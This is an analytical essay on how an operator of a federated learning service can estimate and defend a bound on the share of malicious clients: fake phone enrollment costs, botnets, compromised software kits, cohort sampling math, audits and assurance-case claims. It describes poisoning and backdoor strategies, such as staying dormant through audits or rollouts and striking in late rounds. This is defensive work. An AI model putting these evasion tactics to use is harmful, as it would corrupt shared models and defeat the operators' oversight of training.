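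The price per phone matters just as much, and it depends on the enrollment rules. If an attacker could enroll fake clients for $1 each, the same $2.5 million would buy 2.5 million of them. They would make up 0.25 percent of the clients in a service with a billion honest phones, but 71 percent in a service with a million.

Attestation also limits what the $25 buys. A rooted phone would fail a check that requires a locked bootloader, so an attacker who buys cheap phones has to leave the system software unmodified and poison the data instead. The $25 excludes the cost of SIM cards, electricity and staff, and isn't reduced by the phones' resale value.

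Attacker percentages are even less transferable from one system to another when the clients are organizations. In a system of five hospitals, the smallest possible attacker share above zero is one hospital, or 20 percent. Krum requires more than 2f + 2 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it can tolerate one attacker among five hospitals and none among four.

### Infected phones

Known infections give a rough check on whether one party can control this many phones. In July 2025, Google sued the operators of a botnet called BADBOX 2.0, which it said had infected more than ten million devices. That is more than a hundred times the 100,000 phones in the estimate for a billion-phone service, and the operators didn't have to buy the devices at $25 each.

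Few of these devices would get past a server that checks attestation properly. Google described them as uncertified devices running the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections, so they should fail Play Integrity's device level. But many were cheap TV boxes, and if an app runs on TV boxes and its server admits any device that can run it, a botnet like this could supply a large share of the clients.

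By contrast, an attacker who relies on harmful apps on ordinary phones controls far fewer devices, but those devices look normal. Google's Android security review for 2018 found harmful apps on 0.08 percent of devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and on 0.68 percent of devices that also installed them from elsewhere. Most such phones would pass attestation, because a harmful app usually leaves the operating system unchanged.

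The 0.1 percent limit for data poisoning falls within that range, but the infection rates are only a loose guide to what one attacker could hold. They are years old and count only what Google recognized as harmful. They also combine the victims of many unrelated attackers, so any one attacker would hold a fraction of them. Android isolates apps from each other, so a harmful app normally can't reach the examples that a keyboard has stored for training unless it exploits a flaw in Android or in the keyboard. For these reasons, 0.1 percent seems high for a single malware operator on a well-attested service, and I would not expect such an operator to get near 10 percent.

 

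### Insiders and shared software

An attacker could plausibly control a double-digit percentage of a large service's clients by compromising the software they all run. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention an insider at the app's developer as a more likely route to such a share than a botnet. They exclude this case because an insider would probably control the server too, and robust aggregation doesn't protect against a dishonest server.

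That is a fair reason to ignore an engineer who can change both the app and the server, but not to ignore a supplier. If the keyboard app includes another company's software kit, for instance to show ads or report crashes, someone could slip malicious code into the kit's next release. The code would run with the app's permissions, so it could rewrite the stored training examples or change the finished update. The server would remain uncompromised, and the phones would still pass attestation because the developer signed the app and nobody modified the operating system.

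The attacker's share is then the share of clients running the bad version. If the developer sends each new version to 10 percent of phones first, the attacker starts with about 10 percent of clients. When the release is complete, the attacker has nearly all of them, and every rule that relies on an honest majority fails. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption in *BadSampler*, where malicious code enters the system through development or maintenance. Code introduced that way would be unlikely to stay on only 10 percent of clients.

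Android's attestation record includes the app's version, so an operator can limit the damage. For a week or two, the server could give phones running a new version only a few places in each cohort and compare their updates with those from phones on the previous version. An attacker could evade this check by keeping the malicious code inactive during that time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the clients are organizations. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training, which is harder than a quick theft of data. A member that attacked its partners would breach its contract and might face criminal charges. The researchers therefore tested only poisoning by the organizations' own users, such as bank customers who supply false data. With 50 organizations, this had no noticeable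 effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across the organizations or concentrated in a few.

These are good reasons to think that an attack is unlikely, but they are little help in estimating its size if it happens. Members of a consortium may also share a weakness. If one contractor maintains the training software at two of five hospitals, whoever compromises the contractor controls 40 percent of the clients. An operator would do better to count the parties that administer the clients than the members.

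### From enrolled clients to the cohort

All the shares so far are of enrolled clients, but the aggregation rule is applied only to updates from the cohort. Because the cohort is chosen at random, the attacker's share of it varies from round to round. If attackers are 10 percent of the clients from which the server draws and each cohort has 50 places, the average cohort contains five attackers. An operator who wants some margin might set Krum or the trimmed mean to allow for ten.

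The number of attackers in a cohort roughly follows a binomial distribution, which gives more than ten attackers in about 0.9 percent of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that means about nine breaches, and the chance of having none is below one in 10,000. The table shows how these figures change with the allowance.

| Attackers allowed for, of 50 | Rounds breached, 5% attackers | At least one breach in 1,000 rounds | Rounds breached, 10% attackers | At least one breach in 1,000 rounds |
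|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | Near certain | 38% | Near certain |
| 10 | 0.003% | 3% | 0.9% | Near certain |
| 15 | Under 0.000001% | Under 0.001% | 0.002% | 1.7% |

An attacker with 10 percent of clients is almost certain to exceed the ten-attacker allowance, but one with 5 percent is unlikely to, so small errors in the estimated share matter a great deal. Raising the allowance to 15 would also make a breach unlikely, but the server would then have to discard or give less weight to far more honest updates in every round.

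Chen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that attacks are harder than researchers assume. In their example, the server picks ten of 100 clients each round, and an attack needs at least four of the ten to be malicious. To get at least four with 99 percent probability, the attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 clients. (Drawing without replacement, as a real server would, lowers this to 69.) They also calculate that a client has a 0.001 percent chance of being picked five rounds in a row.

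Both calculations are right, but the attacker's task may be easier than the one they describe. With only 20 of the 100 clients, an attacker would still have four or more in about 11 percent of rounds. The chance of five picks in a row is for one particular client, but an attacker with 20 clients can use whichever ones the server picks. At least one would be in the cohort in about 90 percent of rounds, and the chance of having at least one in each of five successive rounds is about 61 percent. Whether small shares are safe depends on whether the attack must succeed in nearly every round or only occasionally. A backdoor that fades between rounds may need constant renewal, whereas under Krum a single round with too many malicious clients lets the attacker choose the whole update.

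### How large a cohort has to be

Allouah and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing the cohort size. They began with a cohort of one, where training can succeed only if the server never picks a Byzantine client. The probability of that is (1 − β)^T, where β is the Byzantine share of all clients and T is the number of rounds. With β at 1 percent and 1,000 rounds, it is 0.004 percent. Larger cohorts are safer because the Byzantine share of each one stays closer to β.

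They proved that a cohort is large enough to allow a safe setting if it has at least

ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D + 2

clients, with the fraction rounded up. Here p is the probability that no round has more Byzantine clients than the server allows for, and that allowance has to stay under half of the cohort. D measures how far β is from one half. It works out to −½ ln(4β(1 − β)), so it is large when attackers are rare and shrinks to zero as they approach half of the clients.

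For 10 percent attackers, D is 0.511. With 1,000 rounds and p at 99 percent, the logarithm is 12.9. Dividing gives 25.3, which rounds up to 26, and adding 2 gives a cohort of 28. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Byzantine share of all clients | Smallest cohort for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 40% | 634 |

Adding rounds raises the minimum only slightly, because T appears inside a logarithm. At 10 percent, going from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds raises it from 28 to 32. Allouah and colleagues also showed that no system that picks clients uniformly at random can lower the minimum by more than a constant factor.

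In one of their experiments, 30 of 150 clients were Byzantine, and training over 500 rounds failed when the server picked fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives a minimum of 57, roughly twice the number needed in that case.

Meeting the minimum cohort size keeps attackers from taking over a round, but the model may still be poor. The remaining error grows with the fraction of Byzantine clients the server must allow for, which is high near the minimum. In a test where 15 of 150 clients were Byzantine, the minimum cohort was 26 clients. A cohort that size would contain 2.6 attackers on average, but the server had to allow for 11. Part of the error comes from differences between honest clients' data, and running more rounds doesn't remove that part. A larger cohort reduces the fraction the server must allow for, with diminishing returns. With 1,000 clients, 20 percent of them Byzantine, selecting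 about a fifth of all clients per round brings the error to the best achievable order of magnitude.

This theory suits phone services quite well, since their cohorts are often in the hundreds or thousands. But it requires the operator to already know an upper bound on β and the server to pick uniformly at random from all n clients. A phone service can't pick this way, because it can only choose from phones that are available.

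### Attackers who are always available

Honest phones are available only part of the time, while an attacker can keep every phone ready all day. If attackers hold a share f of the enrolled clients and are available a fraction a of the time, while honest phones are available a fraction h, the attacker's share of available clients is

f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·h).

Suppose an attacker's clients are always available and honest phones are available 5 percent of the time. An attacker with 0.1 percent of enrolled clients then controls 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or 2 percent, of the available clients. That share rises to 17 percent with 1 percent of enrollment and to half with 4.8 percent.

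Assuming that five percent of phones are available at once may favor the operator. In 2019, Google described a system with tens of millions of phones, of which tens of thousands might be available at once, or on the order of 0.1 percent.

| Share of enrolled clients | Share of available clients, honest phones available 5% of the time | Same, honest phones available 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
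| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |

In the last column, the 2021 estimate for model poisoning becomes 9 percent of available clients, and the estimate for data poisoning becomes half of them. This is a worst case, in which the server samples uniformly from the connected clients and doesn't detect that some phones are always connected. Still, an operator can't infer an attacker's share of a cohort from an enrolled share of 0.01 percent without measuring how often honest phones are available.

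A larger share of available phones makes the breaches calculated above more likely. An attacker with 1 percent of enrollment and 17 percent of available phones would exceed an allowance of ten in a cohort of 50 in about 21 percent of rounds. The formula of Allouah and colleagues should also use the available share as β, which raises the minimum cohort in this case from 10 to 48.

### What a participation cap does

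Being available all day helps an attacker much less if the server itself counts and limits contributions. In an example with ten million enrolled phones, the attacker runs 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Training takes 1,000 rounds with 5,000 phones each, so there are five million places to fill. Honest phones are available 5 percent of the time.

Without a cap on how often each client contributes, the attacker gets 2 percent of the places, about 98,000, or nearly ten for each of its phones. If the server lets each client contribute only once per run, the attacker gets at most 10,000 places, or 0.2 percent. That share assumes that enough different honest phones become available during the run to fill the other places.

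The cap's effect depends on its period. If training lasts ten days and each phone may contribute once per day, the attacker's 10,000 phones could make up to 100,000 contributions. That is more than they would have made without a limit, so the cap would do nothing.

Even a cap for the whole run limits only the attacker's total contributions. Krum and the trimmed mean need a limit in every round, and the attacker can choose when to contribute. If it holds its phones back until the end, about half of the honest phones will already have contributed and can't return. About 250,000 of the remaining honest phones would be available at a time, along with all 10,000 of the attacker's. The attacker would then hold about 4 percent of the available phones in those last rounds, double its share without the cap.

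The server could avoid this by drawing a random sample from the enrollment list for each round and keeping the round open for a day, so that most invited phones get a chance to charge. If half of the invited honest phones took part, an attacker with 0.1 percent of enrollment would have about 0.2 percent of the average cohort, and it couldn't choose which rounds to join. But 1,000 consecutive one-day rounds would take almost three years, so the method is practical only for training that needs a few dozen large rounds.

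## What evidence makes an attacker-fraction bound credible?

Papers on robust federated learning usually assume a maximum share of malicious clients. *DP2Guard* (2025), a defense for industrial devices, sets it at one half. Mozaffari and colleagues concede that estimating the number of malicious updates accurately "can be a challenging task". An operator writing an assurance case needs evidence for the number, because a reviewer will ask where it came from.

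No log or test measures the attacker's share directly. But the operator can break the premise into five smaller claims, each about something it can test:

1. Each client identity costs an attacker at least a stated amount.
2. One device or member organization can hold only a limited number of identities.
3. The server controls how often each identity takes part.
4. Few genuine clients are compromised.
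5. The operator finds out in time when any of this stops being true.

In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing assurance cases, a case includes claims, evidence, the arguments that connect them, and defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn any of the other parts (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). The table gives weak evidence, stronger evidence and a likely defeater for each claim.

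| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per identity | A document describing the enrollment rules | Trials in which the operator pays people to enroll fakes | A leaked attestation key, or cheap rented phones |
| Identities per device | The phone platform's documentation | Failed attempts to enroll one phone twice | A flaw in secure hardware, or a server that skips the check during an outage |
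| Participation | A limit inside the app | Server records that an outsider can verify | Honest phones respond less often than assumed |
| Few compromised clients | Infection rates from other populations | An audit of randomly chosen clients | Malicious code in an app release |
| Timely detection | No known incidents | Drills with planted fakes | An attacker who behaves honestly until the last rounds |

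### The numbers one service would need

Suppose a service has a million honest phones, selects cohorts of 50 and uses a rule that tolerates ten bad updates. An attacker needs about 10,100 phones to hold 1 percent of enrollment, which would cost about $250,000 at $25 each. As calculated earlier, if honest phones are available 5 percent of the time and the attacker's phones are always available, the attacker holds 17 percent of the available phones. That is enough to exceed the rule's limit in about a fifth of rounds.

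Limiting each phone to one contribution per training run does little here. A run of 1,000 rounds has 50,000 places, and without the limit the attacker would fill about 8,400 of them, less than one for each phone it controls. With the limit, the attacker still starts with 17 percent of the available phones, and its share falls only to about 8 percent by the last round as its phones use up their turns.

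The operator can instead work backward from a share that the rule can withstand. The table compares what that share would cost the attacker under three designs.

| Design | Share the attacker can hold | Phones needed | Cost at $25 each | Chance of any breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts of 50, limit of 10, drawn from available phones, 1,000 rounds | 5% | 2,632 | $65,800 | 3% |
| Cohorts of 500, limit of 100, drawn from available phones, 1,000 rounds | 13% | 7,471 | $186,800 | 0.5% |
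| Cohorts of 50, limit of 10, random invitations, 30 rounds | 5% | 26,316 | $657,900 | 0.1% |

The last design uses the day-long rounds with random invitations described earlier. The server invites a few hundred phones and randomly picks 50 of the updates it receives, because using the first 50 would favor phones that are always ready. If half of the invited honest phones respond, the attacker needs ten times as many phones as in the first design. However, a month of training uses only 1,500 updates, which might be enough to adjust an existing model but probably not to train one from scratch.

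Suppose the operator adopts this design and wants to claim protection against an attacker with $500,000. At $20 per phone, the attacker could buy 25,000. Another 1,000 phones, 0.1 percent of the genuine ones, might be faulty or compromised. If all 26,000 always respond and only half of the honest phones do, the 26,000 make up just under 5 percent of the responding phones. The operator therefore needs evidence that identities cost at least $20 each, that a phone can hold only one, that at least half of the honest phones respond, and that no more than 0.1 percent of the genuine phones are faulty or compromised.

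### What an identity costs

A design document shows how much the operator intended an attack to cost. Google's help page *Verify your account* says Google limits how many accounts each phone number can create, but it doesn't give the limit. It suggests that people who reach the limit use a friend's or relative's number. A reviewer would learn from this page that the limit exists, but not how much an extra account costs.

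Buying fake accounts gives better evidence. In the ten-month study described in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014), researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and obtained a random sample of 300,000 more from Google. They found that criminals widely used free internet phone services to avoid paying for phone numbers. Verification still had an effect, since phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as other accounts, according to slides from the study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues.

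An operator could run a similar trial on its own service. It would pay security testers, and perhaps vendors of fake accounts, to enroll as many fake clients as they could by any method that didn't harm real users. It would keep the fake clients' updates out of the real model. After a month, it would divide the total payment by the number of fake clients still enrolled.

Such a trial can disprove a minimum price but can't prove one. If testers enroll fakes for $8 each, an attacker can too, so the claimed $20 minimum is false. If the testers' cheapest method costs $30, someone else may still know a cheaper one. The operator can strengthen the claim by hiring several independent teams, repeating the trial, and explaining why its rules force every attacker to obtain a physical phone.

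The size of the trial matters too, because some attacks cost a lot to develop and very little to repeat. If a team spends $40,000 finding a way around attestation and then $1 on each fake client, the average cost per fake is $401 in a trial with 100 fakes and $2.60 in one with 25,000. The operator should therefore ask testers for their fixed and per-client costs separately and calculate the average for the number of fakes an attacker would need.

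*The Price of Forgery*, a paper posted on an Ethereum research forum, proposes the same kind of measure for systems that check whether a user is a unique person. It defines the price of forgery as the cost of forging an identity that a given method will accept, and argues that only a market can set that price objectively. Market prices have the advantage of reflecting tricks the operator hasn't thought of. But clients of a particular keyboard model may have no sellers, and so no market price, until someone wants to attack the model.

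### What certified hardware adds

Manufacturers can have an independent laboratory test the secure hardware that holds a phone's keys. The best-known scheme, Common Criteria, rates products by the attack potential they resist. The laboratory scores an attack by the time, expertise, design knowledge, device access and equipment it requires. The highest rating means the product resisted attackers with high attack potential. FIDO, an industry group for secure sign-in, certifies authenticators at levels that rise from basic software protection to resistance against physical attacks. PSA Certified and SESIP, aimed mainly at connected devices, also have graded levels.

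These ratings help support a claim about price, but they describe the effort of breaking one device, and the operator needs the cost per client. Suppose extracting an attestation key from a highly rated chip costs $200,000 in laboratory work. If the attacker then enrolls 25,000 fake clients before Google revokes the key, each one costs $8, well below the required $20.

The operator could limit how many clients each attestation key supports, but many honest phones share a factory-installed key. If 10,000 of the service's honest clients share one, a limit below 10,000 would shut some of them out. Remotely provisioned keys aren't shared this way, so the limit for phones that use them can be one client per key, and the same break would then cost $200,000 per client. Certification is therefore much stronger evidence for newer phones than for older ones.

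A certificate applies to a particular product version and the attacks in the evaluation's scope. It doesn't show that the manufacturer handled keys properly before they reached the chip, and many leaks come from mishandling at that stage. A-SIT Plus' *Threat Models and Risks* advises treating attestation as "a strong signal, not a proof of perfect secrecy". For servers, the operator should also check whether the evaluation covered physical attacks, since Intel and AMD exclude the kind that broke their attestation in 2025.

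### Limits on the server

The claim that each phone holds one client is fairly easy to test. Testers can try to enroll a phone again after reinstalling the app, resetting the phone or using an altered copy of the app, and the operator can record whether the server refuses. Testers should also try this while the attestation service is unavailable.

An operator can use logs from normal operation to count the clients that use each attestation key, the second enrollments the server rejected and the phones that responded to invitations. If every attacking phone responds, the overall response rate will be slightly higher than the honest rate, so the operator should estimate the honest rate from phones it trusts, such as those of employees. This estimate is approximate, because employees may charge their phones at different times from other users.

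A reviewer may also doubt the logs, because the operator writes them. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) addresses a similar problem to protect clients' privacy from a dishonest server. In the training method it studies, the server chooses each cohort based on which clients took part earlier. A dishonest server could restore an old copy of that history and repeat a round with a different cohort.

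To prevent this, a small program in the server's TEE signs a proof of each step, and randomly chosen clients check the proof before the round can finish. Each client does a small, constant amount of extra work. Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that a forged proof would have about a one in 100 million chance of passing. The same technique could help an operator show an outside reviewer that the server applied its participation rule.

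However, the calculation assumes that random selection is unlikely to give colluding clients control of the audit. If an attacker already controlled most of the clients, it would control many of the auditors too. The proofs can therefore support a claim about participation, but they can't also show that few clients are malicious. They also depend on the server's hardware, and the paper uses Intel's SGX as its main example.

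### Auditing a random sample

The claim that few genuine clients are compromised needs evidence about those clients. Published infection rates are only a loose guide, but the operator can closely examine a random sample of enrolled clients, for example by requiring a new attestation, reviewing the enrollment record and contacting the owner.

If a share p of all clients is bad and the audit always recognizes a bad client, the chance of finding none in n random picks is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1 percent and n at 3,000, that chance is just under 5 percent, so finding none supports a bound of about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A common shortcut for the 95 percent bound when none are found is 3 divided by the sample size.

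No real audit recognizes every bad client. Training data stays on the phone, so an auditor may not see that someone has typed the same brand name thousands of times. If the audit catches a share d of the bad clients it examines, the sample must grow to about 3 / (p × d) to support a bound of p on the attacker fraction. With p = 0.001, an audit that catches one in five needs 3 / (0.001 × 0.2), or 15,000 clients.

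The operator also has to measure d. It can do this by adding the fakes from the price trial to the audit without telling the auditors. Suppose the auditors catch 40 of 200, or 20 percent. Because 200 is a small sample, the true rate could be as low as about 15 percent, which would raise the number of clients to audit to about 20,000. Each of the two estimates has 95 percent confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90 percent. The planted fakes don't measure how well auditors recognize compromised phones that belong to real people, which could be much harder to spot.

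A few bad results change the bound considerably:

- **One bad client found.** If the audit of 15,000 finds one bad client, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent.
- **No response.** If 30 of 3,000 sampled clients ignore the audit, the cautious choice is to count them as bad, since an attacker would have good reason not to answer. The bound then rises to about 1.4 percent, even if all the others are fine.

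An audit can also test the wider claim about the attacker's share. If an attacker had already enrolled 25,000 bought phones, those phones would make up 2.4 percent of enrollment. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 73 of them. An audit that caught one in five of those would find about 15, and would be extremely unlikely to find none.

An audit of client behavior works only if the phones already show signs of the attack. An attacker can buy genuine phones, install the genuine app, use each phone normally and train honestly until the final rounds. Until then, d is zero in the formula, so no sample is large enough to detect the attack. The attacker can also wait until the audit is over and then buy phones or take over existing clients.

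Waiting may even help the attacker, because a backdoor added in the last few rounds has less time to fade before release. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that models forget most backdoors if the compromised clients don't take part regularly. The operator can make waiting harder by looking for signs that many clients have one owner, instead of signs of misbehavior. Hundreds of phones enrolled from one network and rarely used for anything else would be one such sign. An attacker can hide these signs too, but that costs money, which supports the price claim.

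### Finding out in time

Known incidents provide little evidence either way. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, and its examples of real incidents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. It describes none of them as a federated system. But an attack that only lowers accuracy may never produce an incident report. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85 percent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 percent because of poisoning. Its operator would have no reason to think a higher score was possible.

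Enrollment logs can reveal a sudden attack, but are less useful against a slow one. Suppose the service normally enrolls 2,000 new phones a day. An attacker who adds 25,000 phones in a week raises the daily number by about 3,600, which anyone watching would notice. Over three months, the same attack adds about 280 a day, a 14 percent increase that might be mistaken for the effect of an advertisement. Over a year, it adds 68 a day, or about 3 percent.

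Google's revocation list shows when an attestation key has leaked, though it may lag by several days. A-SIT Plus suggests that operators with higher security needs also keep their own list, for instance to block a suspicious key before Google does. It also reports that some sellers advertise "VIP" keys that supposedly stay valid for months or years. It advises skepticism, but an operator can't rule out that a private key lasts that long.

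The operator doesn't have to detect an attack before the next round if it can still undo the damage. It could save the model after every round and wait two weeks after training before releasing the final one. If Google revoked a key during that time, the operator could find the clients that depended on it, go back to the last model saved before they joined, and repeat the later rounds without them. This would catch most openly traded keys, which reportedly last a couple of weeks at most, but not well-hidden ones.

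The operator can test this process by planting fakes at random times and checking whether its staff find them before the release date. If they find all 60 planted fakes, the operator can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of fakes of that kind. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method from the testers.

### A price instead of a probability

Some of the probabilities in this case are sound because the operator creates the randomness. The server draws the cohort at random, so it can calculate the chance of getting more than ten bad updates when the attacker controls 5 percent of clients. The same is true of an audit sample. But the number of phones an attacker buys isn't random, because the attacker chooses it after studying the defenses.

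The main objection to a claim such as "there is a 95 percent chance that no attacker controls more than 1 percent of clients" is that an attacker might respond to the published bound by exceeding it. Past years without an attack are also weak evidence of what will happen once the model becomes worth attacking. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates confidence with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20. That record is useful because the weather doesn't respond to the forecast.

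The operator can avoid the problem by bounding the cost, claiming that nobody can exceed the rule's limit without spending at least a certain amount. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* gives an economic version of this argument, in which an attack is worthwhile only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of an identity, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application. In the example, the attacker needs about 25,300 identities in addition to the 1,000 bad genuine phones. At $20 each, the attack makes financial sense only if spoiling the model is worth more than about $506,000.

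| Average price per identity | Cost of reaching 5 percent of responding phones |
|---|---|
| $1 | $25,300 |
| $5 | $126,500 |
| $20 | $506,000 |
| $100 | $2,530,000 |

Someone still has to judge how much an attacker might spend, and motives are uncertain. A government or a rival company may accept a large loss. But this judgment is now separate from the technical evidence, so a reviewer who thinks $500,000 is too low can see how much each identity would have to cost for the bound to hold against a larger budget.

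Gitcoin, an organization that funds open-source software, suggests using the cost of forgery to cap what each user can receive, so that a fake identity earns less than it costs. This works when a project pays individual accounts. But a poisoned model gives the attacker one large benefit instead of a small payment per client, so a federated learning operator has to compare that benefit with the total cost of the attacker's clients.

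NIST makes a similar argument for testing. It acknowledges that many defenses have no theoretical guarantee, but says testing is still useful because it can raise the difficulty of an attack above attackers' "threshold of effort or capability".

### What the guidance says about confidence

NIST says that attacks on a federated model's overall accuracy usually require the attacker to control a large percentage of clients, which makes a limit on that percentage valuable. It also says that motivated adversaries can get past robust aggregation rules by designing their updates around them, and that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because their assumptions and methods differ. But NIST's taxonomy deliberately doesn't cover how organizations should make decisions based on this evidence, so an operator can't cite it to justify a particular limit on the attacker's share of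 clients.

Guidance on assurance cases helps more with the form of the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) separates claims that contain a number from absolute claims. Confidence in a numerical claim describes how sure the operator is about the number, while confidence in an absolute claim is a separate estimate of whether the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues relay the Assurance 2.0 developers' recommendation that a number that matters to the decision should be part of the argument itself. In federated learning, the claim should therefore state the cost and the limit of ten updates, with evidence for both.

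High confidence in the whole case is hard to reach because every part has to hold. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95 percent confidence in the overall claim required 99.3 percent confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgments about uncertain future events.

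With five claims, the operator needs to be about 99 percent confident in each. At 90 percent each, the combined confidence would be only 59 percent. That calculation treats the claims as independent, but one leaked attestation key would undermine both the price and the limit of one client per phone. Barrett and colleagues also used a simpler method, which adds up the doubt about each claim. If that doubt is 1 percent per claim, the total is at most 5 percent, even if one event could defeat several claims.

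A different measure counts defeaters, or doubts about the assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|12 means that the operator has resolved nine of the 12 doubts it identified. This doesn't express a 75 percent probability. It also gives every doubt the same weight, so a leaked key counts no more than a missing log file. *Assurance 2.0* says confidence should reflect both the number and the severity of the defeaters the operator has dealt with.

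Barrett and colleagues note that car electronics and aircraft software have standards that specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI has none. They also recommend having outsiders look for defeaters. An operator of a federated system could ask an independent team to review the case and find the cheapest way to make the claim false.

### The claim and what should void it

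For the example service, the operator could write:

> In a training run of up to 30 rounds, an adversary who spends less than $500,000 to obtain clients has less than a 0.1 percent chance of making more than ten of the 50 updates in any round Byzantine.

The claim holds only under these conditions:

- Up to 25,000 identities cost an attacker at least $20 each on average, including the cost of developing the attack.
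- Each phone can enroll only one client.
- The server invites phones at random from the enrollment register, gives them a day to respond and chooses 50 of the responding phones at random.
- At least half of the invited honest phones respond.
- No more than 0.1 percent of genuine clients are faulty or compromised.
- The operator repeats its checks for two weeks after training and can return to an earlier model.

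*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and potential impact of each defeater, especially when the operator dismisses it. Reviewers can then reopen a doubt when circumstances change. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigor. An operator has less room to do this if it lists in advance the events that would void its claim.

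| Event | Why the claim no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Google revokes an attestation key that enrolled clients depend on | Some clients may have cost almost nothing |
| Researchers publish a way to extract attestation keys from an accepted phone model | One phone may support thousands of clients |
| A tester or vendor can supply clients in bulk for less than $20 each | $500,000 buys more than 25,000 |
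| The honest response rate falls below half | The attacker's phones make up a larger share of those that respond |
| Malicious code appears in the app or a software kit it contains | Far more than 0.1 percent of clients may be compromised |
| An audit finds more bad clients than the stated bound allows | The allowance for compromised clients is too low |
| The operator changes the cohort size, aggregation rule, number of rounds or enrollment checks | The calculation describes a different system |

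The claim should also expire after a set period, even if no event invalidates it, because prices fall and attackers find new methods. An operator might repeat the price trial every six months and before any important training run. If a trial found that clients cost $5 each, $500,000 would buy 100,000 of them, about 17 percent of the responding phones. The attacker would exceed the rule's limit in about a fifth of rounds, as it did before the operator changed how it selected phones.
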